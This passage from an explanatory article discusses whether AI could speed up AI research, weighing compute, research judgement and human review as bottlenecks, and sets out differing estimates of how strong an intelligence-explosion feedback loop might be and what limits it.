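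Computing power for experiments is a more natural explanation inside a large laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Automated research also needs a lot of computing power. Si and colleagues ran experiments on up to 1,024 graphics processors at once to score one batch of 128 ideas for training language models, even though those models were thousands of times smaller than the ones companies sell.

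The two explanations overlap, because better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. If one proposal in a hundred works, a laboratory has to test a hundred on average to find a success. A researcher who can pick out a group in which one in ten works needs only ten tests. A laboratory with poor judgement will therefore seem to be short of chips. Conversely, a laboratory with unlimited chips could test everything at full size and would need much less judgement. This is the same substitution problem that Whitfill and Wu could not settle with spending data.

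The third candidate is human review. People have to decide which results to believe, and agents can produce results much faster than they can read them. In the 2025 study, Si and colleagues found that an expert took about 52 minutes to review a four-page paper. Machine-written papers may take longer. Nguyen complained that it was impossible to quickly separate what was important in his from the noise.

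Models might take over the reviewing, but the evidence is mixed. In 2024, Si and colleagues tried using automatic judges to assess untested ideas, and the best did little better than chance. By 2026, automatic reviewers could find many of the faults that experts found in a finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could serve as a reward for training better research agents, but they can't tell whether theirs was reliable. Both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

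The answer probably varies with the task. When a program can score the result, as it can for speeding up a training run, judgement matters less and computing power matters more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such work and less with designing architectures, where checking an idea is expensive. They also show why this could make progress speed up and then stall. If two processes each use half of a laboratory's computing power and AI makes only one of them ten times more efficient, the total computing power needed again falls by a factor of 1.8, and further progress depends on the other process.

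### Whether faster research feeds on itself

The dispute matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI does better AI research and so produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by how much a one-point gain in capability adds to the capability of the next generation. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, they estimate, each point has made it roughly 9 per cent more productive.

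Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. A gain of one point then leads to a further 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. The gains shrink each round because the loop strength is below 1. If it were above 1, they would grow. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and that it has been rising.

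The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He refers to the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 gives an idea of how uncertain the inputs are. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his other arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each improvement requires more resources than the last, and progress had not visibly accelerated.

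A later METR report challenges that last point. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's progress had accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. As Noahpinion points out, the report relies on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

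METR's guess is consistent with a speed-up of less than twofold. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano were among those who revised their predictions after the report. Thezvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

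Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, gives the sceptics a different reply, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became superb, where great persistence uncovers many results that people had overlooked. The comparison fits the tasks that Si and colleagues automated, which a program could score. It fits the questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues less well, because nobody can check an experiment's worth the way a mathematician can check a finished proof.

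Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete each cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and argues that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to train and test each new model. Capability might double in one generation and triple in the next, which is faster than exponential growth, but there would still be only two generations a year. Writing code faster can't make a generation shorter than the time needed for training and testing.
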